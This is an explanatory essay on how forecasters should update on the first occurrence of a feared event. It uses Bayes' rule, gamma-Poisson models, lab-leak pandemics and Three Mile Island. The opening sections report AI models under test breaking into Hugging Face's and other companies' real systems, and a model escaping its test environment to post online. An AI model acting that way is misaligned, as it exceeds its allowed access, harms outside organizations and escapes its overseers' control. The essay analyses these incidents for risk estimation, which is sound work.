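# How forecasters should update on the first occurrence of a feared AI behavior

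## First occurrences and the three things a forecaster updates

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind", as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). People had feared such break-ins before any came to light, and some had estimated their probability. Those forecasters now had to decide which numbers to revise, and by how much.

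A first occurrence is the first publicly documented instance of a kind of event that people had named in advance. It bears on three estimates: how many events to expect for a given amount of activity (frequency), how much harm an event does when it happens (severity), and when worse events will happen (timing). Forecasters can easily merge these into a single question about whether to be more or less worried.

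The economist Tyler Cowen separated two of them in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026). He thought a person might, among other updates, worry more because the incident had come sooner than expected and less because it had apparently harmed nobody. He thought the net effect was indeterminate. The blogger Scott Alexander raised frequency in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, where he wondered how many similar cases had happened without the public knowing. He also raised timing, asking how long it would be before an AI system had both the ability and the motivation to escape human control.

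A single event is better evidence for some of these estimates than for others. For frequency, it disproves the claim that such things never happen and makes very low rates less plausible. For severity, it is only one example from what may be a very wide range of harms, so one mild case shows little of that range. For timing, its value as evidence depends on whether the event and worse ones share a cause, such as growing skill at hacking. If they do, an early first case suggests that worse ones will come early too. If the first case happened mainly because somebody misconfigured a network, its date is a poor guide to when worse ones will happen.

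### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the standard method for turning an event into a revised probability. The forecaster's probability before taking the event into account is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood ratio connects them. It is how many times more probable the event is under one hypothesis than under another. With probabilities written as odds (a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3), the rule is a multiplication:

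posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster has two hypotheses about some kind of AI break-in. The chance that at least one comes to light in a given year is 40% if such break-ins are common and 10% if they are rare. She gives "common" a prior of 25%, so her forecast for the coming year is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%. Then a case comes to light. The likelihood ratio is 40/10 = 4, so the odds on "common" rise from 1:3 to 4:3, a posterior of about 57%. Her forecast of at least one case in the following year rises to about 27%.

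So her belief in the "common" hypothesis more than doubles, while her forecast rises by less than ten percentage points. When people argue about how far someone "should update", some may mean the belief and others the forecast.

Only the ratio between the two chances affects the update. If the two chances had been 4% and 1%, the event would have been far more startling, but the odds would have moved by the same factor. An event that was equally probable under every hypothesis has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however dramatic it is. So it helps to ask which part of an event was in doubt. The research group Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that earlier tests had already led people to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. For someone who knew those results, the break-in was weak evidence about ability, but potentially stronger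 evidence about whether a model would choose to do such a thing to pass a test.

By the same arithmetic, a mild first case barely changes an estimate of severity. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two hypotheses, that 1 break-in in 10 does great damage and that 1 in 100 does. A first case without great damage had a 90% chance under the 1-in-10 hypothesis and a 99% chance under the 1-in-100 hypothesis. The ratio is 1.1, which raises the probability of the 1-in-100 hypothesis from 50% to 52%. A first case with great damage would have favored the 1-in-10 hypothesis by a ratio of 10 and raised its probability from 50% to 91%.

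A mild first case is slightly reassuring only if the first event is a fair sample of the later ones. Alexander disputed that assumption in his reply to Cowen, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, giving the example of a hurricane whose outermost cloud brings only light rain. If a danger starts weak and grows, the first case will be mild under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.

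To update on timing, a forecaster compares hypotheses about the pace of progress. Suppose she gives even odds to fast and slow progress in AI hacking, and thinks a first break-in by mid-2026 has a 60% chance if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. If the break-in happens by then, her probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 75%. If she also gives something much worse a 50% chance of happening within two years under fast progress and 10% under slow, her forecast of that worse event rises from 30% to 40%.

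### Why expected updates must cancel out

The first of these forecasters should also work out what she would believe if the year passed quietly. The chance of a quiet year is 60% if break-ins are common and 90% if they are rare, a likelihood ratio of two thirds, so the "common" hypothesis would drop from 25% to about 18%. She expects a case with probability 17.5% and a quiet year with probability 82.5%. Weighting the two posteriors accordingly gives

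0.175 × 57.1% + 0.825 × 18.2% = 25%

which is the prior she started with. This is no accident of the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gives the general rule and its short derivation. For a hypothesis H and a possible event E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the estimates the forecaster may hold later, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is, and today's estimate must equal that average. Mathematicians call this rule the law of total expectation, which LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists as an alternative name. The rule holds for a spread of probabilities as well as for a single one. In an example from *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), an analyst has a spread of beliefs about an unknown success rate, centered on one half, and plans two trials. Two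 successes (a 30% chance) would raise the average success rate in the analyst's beliefs to two thirds, one success (40%) would leave it at one half, and no successes (30%) would lower it to one third. The weighted average of these three results is again one half.

Yudkowsky illustrates breaking the rule with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The trials treated both a bad life and a good one as proof of guilt, because witches were thought to feign virtue. Forecasters can make a milder version of this mistake. Someone who would become much more alarmed after a first AI break-in must become at least slightly less alarmed with each year that passes without one. Someone who is confident that a break-in is coming, and knows it will alarm her, should already feel most of that alarm.

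The rule permits two patterns that are easy to mistake for violations. First, a forecast may move in one direction for a long time. If an event is going to happen, the evidence will on average raise a good forecaster's probability, but she cannot know beforehand that it will happen. Second, a forecaster may expect the probability of "a break-in in the next twelve months" to rise as AI systems become more capable. The rule applies only to a fixed proposition, such as "a break-in before 2033", and "the next twelve months" refers to a different period each day.

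### Exposure and reference class

The 27% forecast for the following year assumed that the opportunities for a break-in would stay the same. This is an assumption about exposure, the amount of activity in which the event could have happened, measured in units such as reactor-years, flights, miles or test runs. A first case after a hundred test runs suggests a much higher frequency than a first case after a million.

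Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, the AI company Anthropic reported how many runs it had reviewed as well as how many incidents it had found. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents in which a model had got into the real systems of an outside organization, or about one per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a million similar runs would be expected to produce about 21 incidents, and this sevenfold increase would be no sign that the models had become worse. The rate also depends on whether forecasters count incidents or the runs involved in them. Four runs attacked the same organization, so the three incidents involved six runs, and counting runs doubles the rate.

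The hard part of calculating the incident rate is choosing the denominator. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. The resulting rate of four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, is nearly useless as a frequency because the wider search included a great deal of activity unrelated to hacking. All four incidents came from cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built, with an internet connection left open by mistake. The relevant exposure may therefore be much smaller than 141,006 runs, and the rate within it much higher.

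A forecaster also has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases she treats as comparable to the one in question. Anthropic at first described its incidents as "quite different" from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment, whereas Claude had gone through an open connection and had been told that everything was a simulation. The two companies' disclosures include one case of models breaking out through an unknown flaw and then entering a company's systems, but five cases of models under test entering a real company's systems without anyone intending it. Between July and September, Anthropic went from seeing its incidents as mainly an operational failure to seeing them as misaligned behavior by the models, which makes the wider class easier to defend.

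Which event counts as first also depends on how the forecaster defines the class. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists earlier candidates. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate most of the work in several successful operations. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that another Claude model had escaped a test environment and, without instruction, posted on public web pages. Neither is quite a case of a model breaking into an outside company on its own initiative, but a forecaster who had defined the feared event more loosely would have updated months before July. The January incident also came before the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody outside Anthropic could have updated on it at the time.

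### How a forecasting question works

Forecasting platforms reduce some of this vagueness by fixing the definition in advance. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts, gives each question resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how it is answered. Metaculus compares these rules to a legal contract. Forecasters enter a probability and may revise it until the closing date. The site's community prediction is the median of their forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. After administrators resolve the question, each forecaster receives a score. The scoring rewards forecasters most for stating the probability they really believe.

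Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) asked whether a report of an AI gaining such access to another computer system would appear before 2025. The question opened on December 9, 2024 and closed the next day, with 29 forecasters and a crowd forecast of 5%. It resolved No. Judging forecasters takes many questions, because a single No is consistent with a forecast of 15% as well as 5% and cannot show whether 5% was a good forecast.

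Other questions are about when an event will happen. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) opened in May 2025, and a crowd of 14 gave a median of July 10, 2028, with the middle half of the probability between January 2027 and May 2030. An event before January 2027 would fall in the earliest quarter of the crowd's distribution. A question can also stop taking forecasts years before it resolves. Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) is about the first report of significant real-world harm from the use of an AI agent. It closed to forecasts in June 2023 but was scheduled to resolve in January 2027, so its crowd forecast reflects only what people thought in 2023.

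First occurrences are especially hard to write questions about. A question about whether a break-in will be "reported" resolves No if the break-in stays secret past the deadline. The feared event may also have happened already. Metaculus had to void a question about whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature because Facebook had introduced it before the question opened, which the question's writer did not know. The site now resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear and as "annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question was wrong.

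A question about a first occurrence resolves Yes once the event happens, so it can't show how people then revised their forecasts of frequency, severity or timing. Seeing those revisions requires other questions that were open both before and after the event. Metaculus also has conditional pairs, which ask for the probability of one event if another happens and if it does not. The gap between the two answers shows how strongly a forecaster links the two events.

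There are two opposed views on how much a first occurrence should change a forecaster's estimates. Alexander argued in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) that an event people had foreseen should change their estimates little. The other view is that the first occurrence is the most informative one there will be. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that for people who had formed no model of the risk, the first occurrence causes "a truly massive update".

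## Lab-leak pandemics: how far one event should move a frequency estimate

Alexander's 2024 argument against learning from dramatic events centers on COVID-19. The disease first appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a laboratory that studied coronaviruses, and people still dispute whether the virus escaped from a lab or reached humans from an animal. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. Carlson reported in *Animal spillover?* (2026) that the debate intensified again in July 2026 after the release of the diaries Anthony Fauci kept during the pandemic, when he was a leading US health official.

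Alexander thought the answer should change estimates of future lab leaks very little. Few people still think leaks are impossible. Researchers were doing dangerous work with viruses, and in his view Chinese safety procedures were mediocre. Whether a virus got out in any one decade is partly luck, so a forecaster who knew these facts should already have had a moderate estimate.

Alexander put numbers on this with a forecaster who gives even odds to two theories. Either lab leaks are common, with a 33% chance per decade of one causing a pandemic, or they are rare, with a 10% chance. Her forecast for a decade is therefore 21.5%. If a leak does cause a pandemic, the likelihood ratio is 33/10 = 3.3, so the "common" theory rises from 50% to 77% and her forecast for the next decade rises to 27.7%. If the decade passes without a leak pandemic, the "common" theory falls to 43% and her forecast to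 19.8%. Alexander rounded the three forecasts to 21%, 27.5% and 20%.

Someone who would ban dangerous virus research at an estimate of 27.5% should probably also ban it at 20%. Learning the origin of COVID would change the decision only for people whose threshold lies between those two figures.

### The update multiplier

The small update comes from the two theories Alexander chose, and a short derivation gives the result for any others. Let p be the chance of the event in one period. The forecaster has several possible values of p, each with a weight, and her forecast is their weighted average, E[p]. When the event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each value by the value itself, because a theory with a 33% chance made the event 3.3 times as probable as a theory with a 10% chance did. Dividing by E[p] makes the weights add up to 1 again. Her new forecast is the average of p under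 the new weights:

new forecast = E[p²] / E[p]

Dividing by the old forecast gives the factor by which it has grown. Since the variance of p is E[p²] − E[p]², this can be written in two ways:

multiplier = E[p²] / E[p]² = 1 + (standard deviation / mean)²

Alexander's forecaster starts with a mean of 21.5% and a standard deviation of 11.5%. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 0.535, and its square is 0.286, so one event raises the estimate to 21.5% × 1.286 = 27.7%, as before.

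Statisticians call this reweighting size bias. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) gives the example of a survey in which students report how many people sat at their cafeteria table. If 20% ate alone, 30% at a table of two, 30% at a table of three and 20% at a table of four, the average answer is 2.5. But the average table held only 2 people, because the survey counts each table once for every person at it. Observing an event gives more weight to high rates, just as the survey gives more weight to larger tables. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) gives the general formula for the new average, which is the one above, and proves that size bias never shifts a distribution downward. So an event that certainly happened can't by itself lower an estimate of its frequency.

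The spread of the forecaster's beliefs now matters as much as their average. For example, three forecasters might all say 20% per decade, each averaging two values they consider equally likely.

| Possible chances per decade | Forecast before | Forecast after an event | Forecast after a decade without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% or 22% | 20% | 20.2% | 19.95% |
| 1% or 39% | 20% | 38% | 15.5% |
| 0% or 40% | 20% | 40% | 15% |

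A forecasting site that collected the three forecasters' probabilities would record the same number for each. Those numbers would not show that one forecaster was about to double her estimate and another would hardly change theirs. To find this out, the site would also have to ask for the spread of each forecaster's estimate, or use a conditional pair of questions, as Metaculus does.

A leak that killed 20 million people and one that killed 20,000 multiply the frequency estimate by the same factor, provided both count as the event in question, because the formula has no term for how dramatic the event was. The death toll affects the estimate only if the theories predict different death tolls, for instance if the theory that leaks are common also predicts that most are mild.

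A dramatic event can still distort the estimate through how people define it afterwards. In *Inferences from alarming events*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1982) worked out what an observer can infer from the size of the first event she notices and the exposure that preceded it. She may mistakenly treat that size as the smallest she would have noticed. For example, after a leak that kills a million people, she may assume that only a leak at least that large would have alarmed her, even though one that killed 100,000 would have too. Pratt and Zeckhauser found that this mistake can easily overstate a risk threefold.

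### Quiet years before the event

The examples so far treat a decade as a single trial. In practice a forecaster watches the years go by, and each quiet year lowers her estimate before any event raises it. The gamma-Poisson model keeps track of both movements. The Poisson part assumes that events arrive independently at a constant average rate, which the forecaster doesn't know. The gamma part describes her beliefs about that rate as a curve over the positive numbers, and two parameters fix the curve: a shape, a, and an exposure, b. She can read them as an imaginary record of a events in b years. Real events and real years are then simply added to the record:

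mean rate before any evidence = a / b

mean rate after n events in T years = (a + n) / (b + T)

For a gamma distribution, the standard deviation is the mean divided by √a, so the multiplier for a first event is 1 + 1/a. Years without an event increase b but do not change a, so the multiplier is the same however long the wait.

Suppose three forecasters start with the same estimate of 0.02 lab-leak pandemics per year but differ in how confident they are in it. Fifty years pass without a lab-leak pandemic, and then one occurs.

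| Shape a | At the start | After 50 quiet years | Just after the event | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.82% | 2% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.18% | 2% | 11 |

All three estimates end where they began because the event came when a rate of 2% a year would predict. They would have ended at 2.2%, 3.3% and 7.3% if it had come after 10 years, and at 1.8%, 1.3% and 1% if it had come after 100. The event raises a given estimate by the same proportion whenever it comes, so these differences in timing matter only because the estimate falls during the wait.

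So the event multiplied the least confident forecaster's estimate by 11, but that only returned it to what it had been 50 years earlier. People who argue over whether a first event "changed everything" may be comparing the new estimate with earlier estimates from different dates.

A forecaster who has no idea what a and b should be can use a default. The oldest is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event at the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S events in T trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that its answer depends on what counts as a trial. After one decade without an earthquake, the rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if the trial is a decade, and 52% if the trial is a year. Their replacement uses the gamma-Poisson model. After S events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years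 is

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

This amounts to an exposure of zero and a shape of 1, as if one event had already happened. After 50 years without a lab-leak pandemic, the chance of at least one in the next 10 years would be 17%. If one then happened, that chance would rise to 31%.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that the first event doesn't count toward S if the observation period begins with it because nobody knows how long people had been watching before. That event was bound to be in the data, so it shows only that such things can happen. A forecaster who named the event in advance and watched for it has a real starting date, so she may count it.

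In gamma-Poisson terms, the beliefs of Alexander's forecaster have a shape of about 3 and an exposure of a little over a century. She is as sure of the rate as someone who had watched roughly three lab-leak pandemics in that time. The actual record contains much less evidence than that. One of Alexander's readers doubted that there had ever been such a pandemic, with the possible exception of COVID. Another mentioned the 1977 influenza outbreak, which some people suspect came from a vaccine trial. Alexander could answer that forecasters also know about laboratory accidents and safety procedures, and that this knowledge can narrow a prior too. How much it narrows the prior is a matter of judgment, and the size of the update depends on it.

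His position is much stronger for events with a long record. He noted that there have been more than a hundred mass shootings by any definition. With a shape parameter of 100, another one raises the estimate by 1%. The economist Bryan Caplan goes further in *Against Recent Events*. He regards "recent events show" as the mark of a demagogue, because everything that has happened lately is tiny evidence compared with all of human history. He allows a few exceptions per century, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall. He promises not to claim vindication when events go his way, and he says even the outcome of a bet shows little.

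In the model's terms, Caplan is saying that a is large. This is plausible for wars and elections, but much less plausible for a technology a few years old, because nearly all of human history contains no exposure to it.

### The hypothesis that the event can't happen

The case for a large update is strongest for a forecaster who seriously doubted that the event was possible, like the one in the first table who gave even odds to 0% and 40%. Any event, however minor, rules out the 0%. The 2010 draft on size bias has a parallel example, in which a surveyor phones random numbers to ask how many lines each household has and never hears the answer "none".

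Laplace's rule has no room for such a forecaster, since it gives zero probability to the claim that an event will never happen. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain how the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane repaired this in 1932. His forecaster begins with a 50% probability that the event never happens and spreads the other 50% evenly over every possible rate. If the event never happens, n quiet trials are certain. If every rate is equally likely, their probability is 1/(n + 1). The likelihood ratio in favor of "never" is therefore n + 1, which raises its probability to (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an event at the next trial, "never" must be false and the event must then occur:

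1/(n + 2) × 1/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)²

After 98 trials without the event, Haldane's forecaster is 99% sure that it never happens, and she gives it a 0.01% chance at the next trial. If it then happens, she rules out "never" and is left with Laplace's rule, which gives 2/101, or about 2%, after one event in 99 trials. Her estimate has grown almost 200-fold. A forecaster who used Laplace's rule throughout would only have gone from 1% to 2%. Both end with the same estimate, so their updates differ only because their estimates differed before the event.

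Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, give a similar example, in which a fully rational person raises their estimate from 0.01% to 1%. They suspect that real people would overshoot, perhaps to 5%. They apply this to what they call virgin risks, which have never happened before and which no one has thought of. For experienced risks, which people know from past cases, they suspect that people adjust too little.

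House prices around St. Louis after the great flood of 1993 fit both halves of the conjecture. In areas that planners expected to flood once in 500 years, where few people had thought about flooding, prices fell by 2 to 5%, whether or not a house had flooded. In areas expected to flood once a century, many of which did flood, prices barely moved. Kousky and colleagues think those owners should have updated too, because two centuries of records are far too short to estimate a once-a-century risk precisely, and the rivers had been changing. Forecasters can therefore take Alexander's advice too readily, since a risk can feel familiar while the data on it are still poor.

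A first occurrence falls between their two categories. People had named it in advance, so it is a contemplated risk, and how much to update depends on how seriously they had taken it. In his 2026 reply to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander himself accepts a substantial update on whether a danger exists at all. He and his critics disagree about how much people already knew, and the formula can represent both views. With a shape of 100, the first event raises the estimate by 1%, and with a shape of 0.1, it multiplies the estimate by 11.

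Bayes' rule doesn't cover an event that someone had never thought of, because it only shifts probability among hypotheses she already had. *Reverse Bayesianism* tests a proposal for such cases, that the old possibilities keep their relative odds when a new one appears. Suppose someone thought a new virus had an 80% chance of coming from a farm and a 20% chance of coming from a wild animal, and then learned that laboratories can leak. If she gives laboratories 25%, the other two become 60% and 15%, still at four to one. The proposal doesn't determine how much probability she should give laboratories.

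In the gamma-Poisson model, the first event is the most informative, since the second multiplies the estimate by only (a + 2)/(a + 1). Under other priors, the second event can be more informative. Alexander wrote that one mass shooting by somebody who shared all his opinions wouldn't change his beliefs, but that two in a row would. Those reactions are consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster is almost certain that some event has a 1% chance each year, and gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a theory on which the chance is 50%. If the event happens in the first year, her estimate rises only to 1.2%, because bad luck is still the better explanation. If it happens again the next year, her estimate jumps to 11%.

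### Remembering the prior

All of this requires the forecaster to know what she believed before the event, and people are bad at remembering that. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Recollection Bias and Its Underpinnings*, surveyed more than 900 American adults about terrorism. Over 60% thought the current risk was no higher than the risk they remembered perceiving before the September 11 attacks and before the Boston Marathon bombing. Attacks that people hadn't expected should have raised their estimates, so many of them probably remembered their earlier estimates as higher than they were. Kousky and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who knew how it ended judged that ending much more probable than those who didn't.

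The multiplier is even harder to work out from memory, because it depends on the spread of the old beliefs as well as their average. Kousky and colleagues call reconstructing that spread afterwards "almost beyond the bounds of human capability". Anyone who plans to dismiss an event because it was already in her distribution should therefore write the distribution down beforehand. Without a written record, "I always expected this" is hard to tell apart from hindsight. A critic who claims to have been completely surprised needs a record for the same reason.

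### How much quiet years should reassure

When a feared event fails to happen a few times, that is only weak evidence against the people who warned of it, though it is often treated as a refutation. Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon in response to new Western arms for Ukraine. On the first theory, each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance of that response, and on the second the chance is zero. After three new types and no nuclear response, a forecaster who began with even odds should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability. It would take 34 new types without a nuclear response to halve the odds on the first theory.

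A warning that assigns a high probability loses credibility much faster. Suppose a pundit puts the chance of a dictatorship after each election at 90%, a skeptic puts it at 0%, and a listener gives the two equal credence. The listener's forecast starts at 45% and falls to 0.09% after three elections without a dictatorship. So a forecaster can learn little from the number of failed alarms until she knows what probability came with each of them.

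The gamma-Poisson model also assumes a constant rate, but some dangers grow over time. Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. Each dose is harmless, the patient stops listening, and 1,000 mg kills him. Every warning was reasonable, since the drug was bound to be toxic at some dose and nobody knew which. The harmless doses were good evidence only about doses of the same size or smaller. Alexander sees the same pattern in warnings about ever larger AI models. A forecaster who counts quiet years with weak models the same as quiet years with strong ones will be reassured too easily.

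Defaults can err in the other direction for events without precedent. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that the rule gives the event a 50% chance on the first trial, and so usually overestimates things that have never happened. The paper suggests choosing a lower first-trial probability based on comparable cases or common sense. In the gamma-Poisson model, a forecaster can do this by raising b, which lowers the starting estimate without changing how strongly a first event moves it.

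### Updating on a doubtful report

So far we have treated the event as certain, but we don't know whether COVID came from a lab. When a forecaster isn't sure an event happened, her new estimate is the average of the estimate she would hold if it had and the one she would hold if it hadn't, weighted by the probability of each.

Suppose the evidence about COVID is four times as likely if the virus leaked from a lab as if it didn't. Alexander's forecaster began with a 21.5% chance of a leak pandemic in the decade, so she now thinks there is a 52% chance that COVID was one. Her forecast for the next decade would be 27.7% if she were sure it was a leak and 19.8% if she were sure it wasn't, so her forecast is now 0.52 × 27.7% + 0.48 × 19.8%, or about 24%. This assumes that the evidence affects her estimate of how often leaks happen only by changing how likely she thinks it is that COVID leaked.

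The lower a forecaster's starting estimate, the more she would learn from a confirmed leak, but the less the same evidence should convince her that one happened. Alexander compares two equally reliable witnesses, one who reports a yellow car and one who reports a UFO. People believe the first and doubt the second. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability to leak pandemics being impossible and a 10% probability to their having a 10% chance per decade. Her forecast is 1% per decade, and a confirmed case would raise it tenfold, to 10%. But evidence that is four times as likely if COVID was a leak only brings her to a 4% probability that it was, which raises her forecast to 1.3%.

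Alexander called this reasoning mathematically correct but dangerous and prone to misfire. Three independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first, would bring this forecaster to a 39% probability of a leak and a forecast of 4.5%. But if she dismisses each one as it arrives and then forgets it, she will never reach those figures. This was less of a problem with the AI break-ins of July 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own models' actions.

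### Alexander's exceptions, and why events matter anyway

Alexander listed several exceptions to his own argument, and the multiplier accounts for two of them. The first is an event that a person had thought nearly impossible. If King Charles turned out to be a lizard in disguise, people should also raise their estimate that Joe Biden is one. The second is an event that reveals a settled fact about how something works. His example is a spouse who cheats at the first opportunity. Suppose a husband thinks there is a 90% chance that his wife would cheat at 2% of opportunities and a 10% chance that she would cheat at 80% of them. His forecast for any one opportunity is about 10%. A single affair raises it to 66%, because his beliefs were divided between two extremes.

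A third exception, which the formula doesn't cover, arises when an event exposes a flaw in the model, so that reweighting the old hypotheses isn't enough. Alexander imagines an investigation that traces a terrorist attack to a secret society that had taken up terrorism only the month before. The forecaster would then need a new attack rate. A reader gave a more realistic example. He had assumed that risky virus research took place under very strict containment, and said that learning otherwise would have changed his estimate even if COVID had never happened. Findings from an investigation can be stronger evidence than the event itself, and forecasters should give them a separate likelihood ratio.

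Other readers objected that an event can change the rate as well as provide evidence about it. A widely reported attack may inspire imitators, and a disaster may lead to precautions that prevent the next one. The multiplier leaves out both effects, so a forecaster has to estimate them separately.

Alexander also thought that dramatic events matter a great deal for coordination, even when informed people learn little from them. He pointed to the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Hollywood insiders already knew that abuse was widespread, and many knew about Weinstein in particular. In his account, the public accusations of 2017 changed what people expected of each other. Everyone who wanted to act could now see that others were ready to join them, so a campaign that would have failed a year earlier became worth joining.

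He expects the same of lab leaks and advises activists to use the moment when it comes. He wrote that in a better world, people would estimate the distribution beforehand, change it by a few percent after the event and carry on with the policy they had already chosen. If he is right, a burst of new laws and campaigns after a first occurrence is poor evidence that well-informed people have changed their estimates, which may have been high all along.

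## Three Mile Island: combining a first accident with an expert estimate

On March 28, 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. American nuclear engineers feared core melts, in which a reactor loses its cooling and the uranium fuel overheats until it melts, and had already published an estimate of their probability. US commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, so the estimate rested mostly on expert judgment. How much the accident should have changed it depended on how much weight that judgment deserved and on whether a partial melt counted as a core melt.

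### The estimate before the accident

The best-known estimate came from the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directed the study, which took 60 people three years. There had been no melt in some 200 reactor-years, so his team had to calculate the rate from the chances of the individual failures that could lead to one. They drew event trees, which start from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system then works. They also used fault trees to combine the failure rates of a safety system's pumps and valves with the rate of human error, which gave the chance that the system would fail.

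The team added up the frequencies of the accident paths that ended in a meltdown and got about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for 100 reactors. They expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. The most likely outcome was no deaths and less than $1 million of damage to other people's property.

The figure of one in 20,000 was the study's median estimate. A table in Martz's *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1979) gives it as 5 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 30 and a mean of 9. A forecast of the chance of a melt should use the mean, which was nearly twice the headline figure. An NRC history says the study's summary presented its low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up an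 outside review. Heising (1980) reports in *Generic Nuclear Safety Issues* that the critics' own estimates were 10 to 30 times higher.

George Apostolakis and Ali Mosleh, engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, combined the study with operating experience in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence* (1979). The paper came out in May, but all its evidence predated the accident. That evidence was 310 reactor-years without a melt and one near miss, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. The fire burned for more than six hours, destroyed thousands of electrical cables and disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor (Lochbaum, 2015, *Fire at the Nuclear Plant*).

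Apostolakis and Mosleh counted the fire as 0.03 of a core melt. If a hundred such fires would lead to three melts on average, counting each fire as 0.03 gives the right total in the long run. The method lets a forecaster learn from near misses, which are much more common than melts, but the 0.03 is a judgment about how close the fire came to causing a melt.

They summarized this experience with a gamma distribution, which the lab-leak forecasters also used, with a shape of 0.12 and an exposure of 120 reactor-years. Its mean is 100 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, which they considered a cautious starting point. But half of its probability lies below 1.6 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, and 5% lies below one melt in 13 trillion reactor-years. A forecaster who starts from this distribution thinks that melts hardly ever happen but allows a small chance that they are common.

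Next they treated WASH-1400 as the opinion of one expert, whose credibility they had to judge. They judged that its most probable rate was likely ten times too low, and they chose the width of the uncertainty after reading its critics. The adjusted opinion had the same effect on their estimate as seeing one melt in 6,667 reactor-years. Combining it with operating experience gave a mean of 17 melts per 100,000 reactor-years and a 95% chance that the rate was below 50. In February 1979, a month before the accident, Rasmussen cited this upper bound to a congressional subcommittee.

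### Whether an expert's estimate can serve as data

Harry Martz, of the Los Alamos laboratory, objected that Apostolakis and Mosleh had used Bayes' rule backwards. They had put the observations into the prior and the expert opinion into the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence at each possible rate. Forecasters usually do the reverse. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) replied that Bayes' rule can take in any kind of new evidence. For events as rare as core melts, they expected that new evidence would almost always be expert opinion.

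They also argued that observations involve opinion. Their example was the scram system, which shuts a reactor down in an emergency. From the same operating experience, the NRC had counted one failure in 7,908 trials, while the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had in one interpretation counted no failures in 114,332 tests. Both counts required a judgment about what qualified as a trial and what qualified as a failure.

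Apostolakis and Mosleh were right about the order of the steps. Bayes' rule multiplies two curves together, and the product is the same whichever one the forecaster calls the prior. The numbers they had put into the curves were a bigger problem. They had given the adjusted opinion over 20 times the exposure of the operating record, so the record should hardly have affected the result. Robert Easterling, a statistician at Sandia National Laboratories, checked this in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1980). The opinion alone gave a most probable rate of 15 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, and adding 0.03 melts in 310 reactor-years left it at 14.8. But Apostolakis and Mosleh had reported 1.8, which almost eliminated their tenfold correction and was close to the unadjusted figure in WASH-1400.

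Easterling traced the problem to the shape of 0.12. A forecaster who considers every rate equally plausible starts with a shape of 1, and each melt she observes adds 1. A shape of 0.12 therefore represents minus 0.88 melts. The expert opinion counted as one melt, so adding the two left only 0.12 of a melt.

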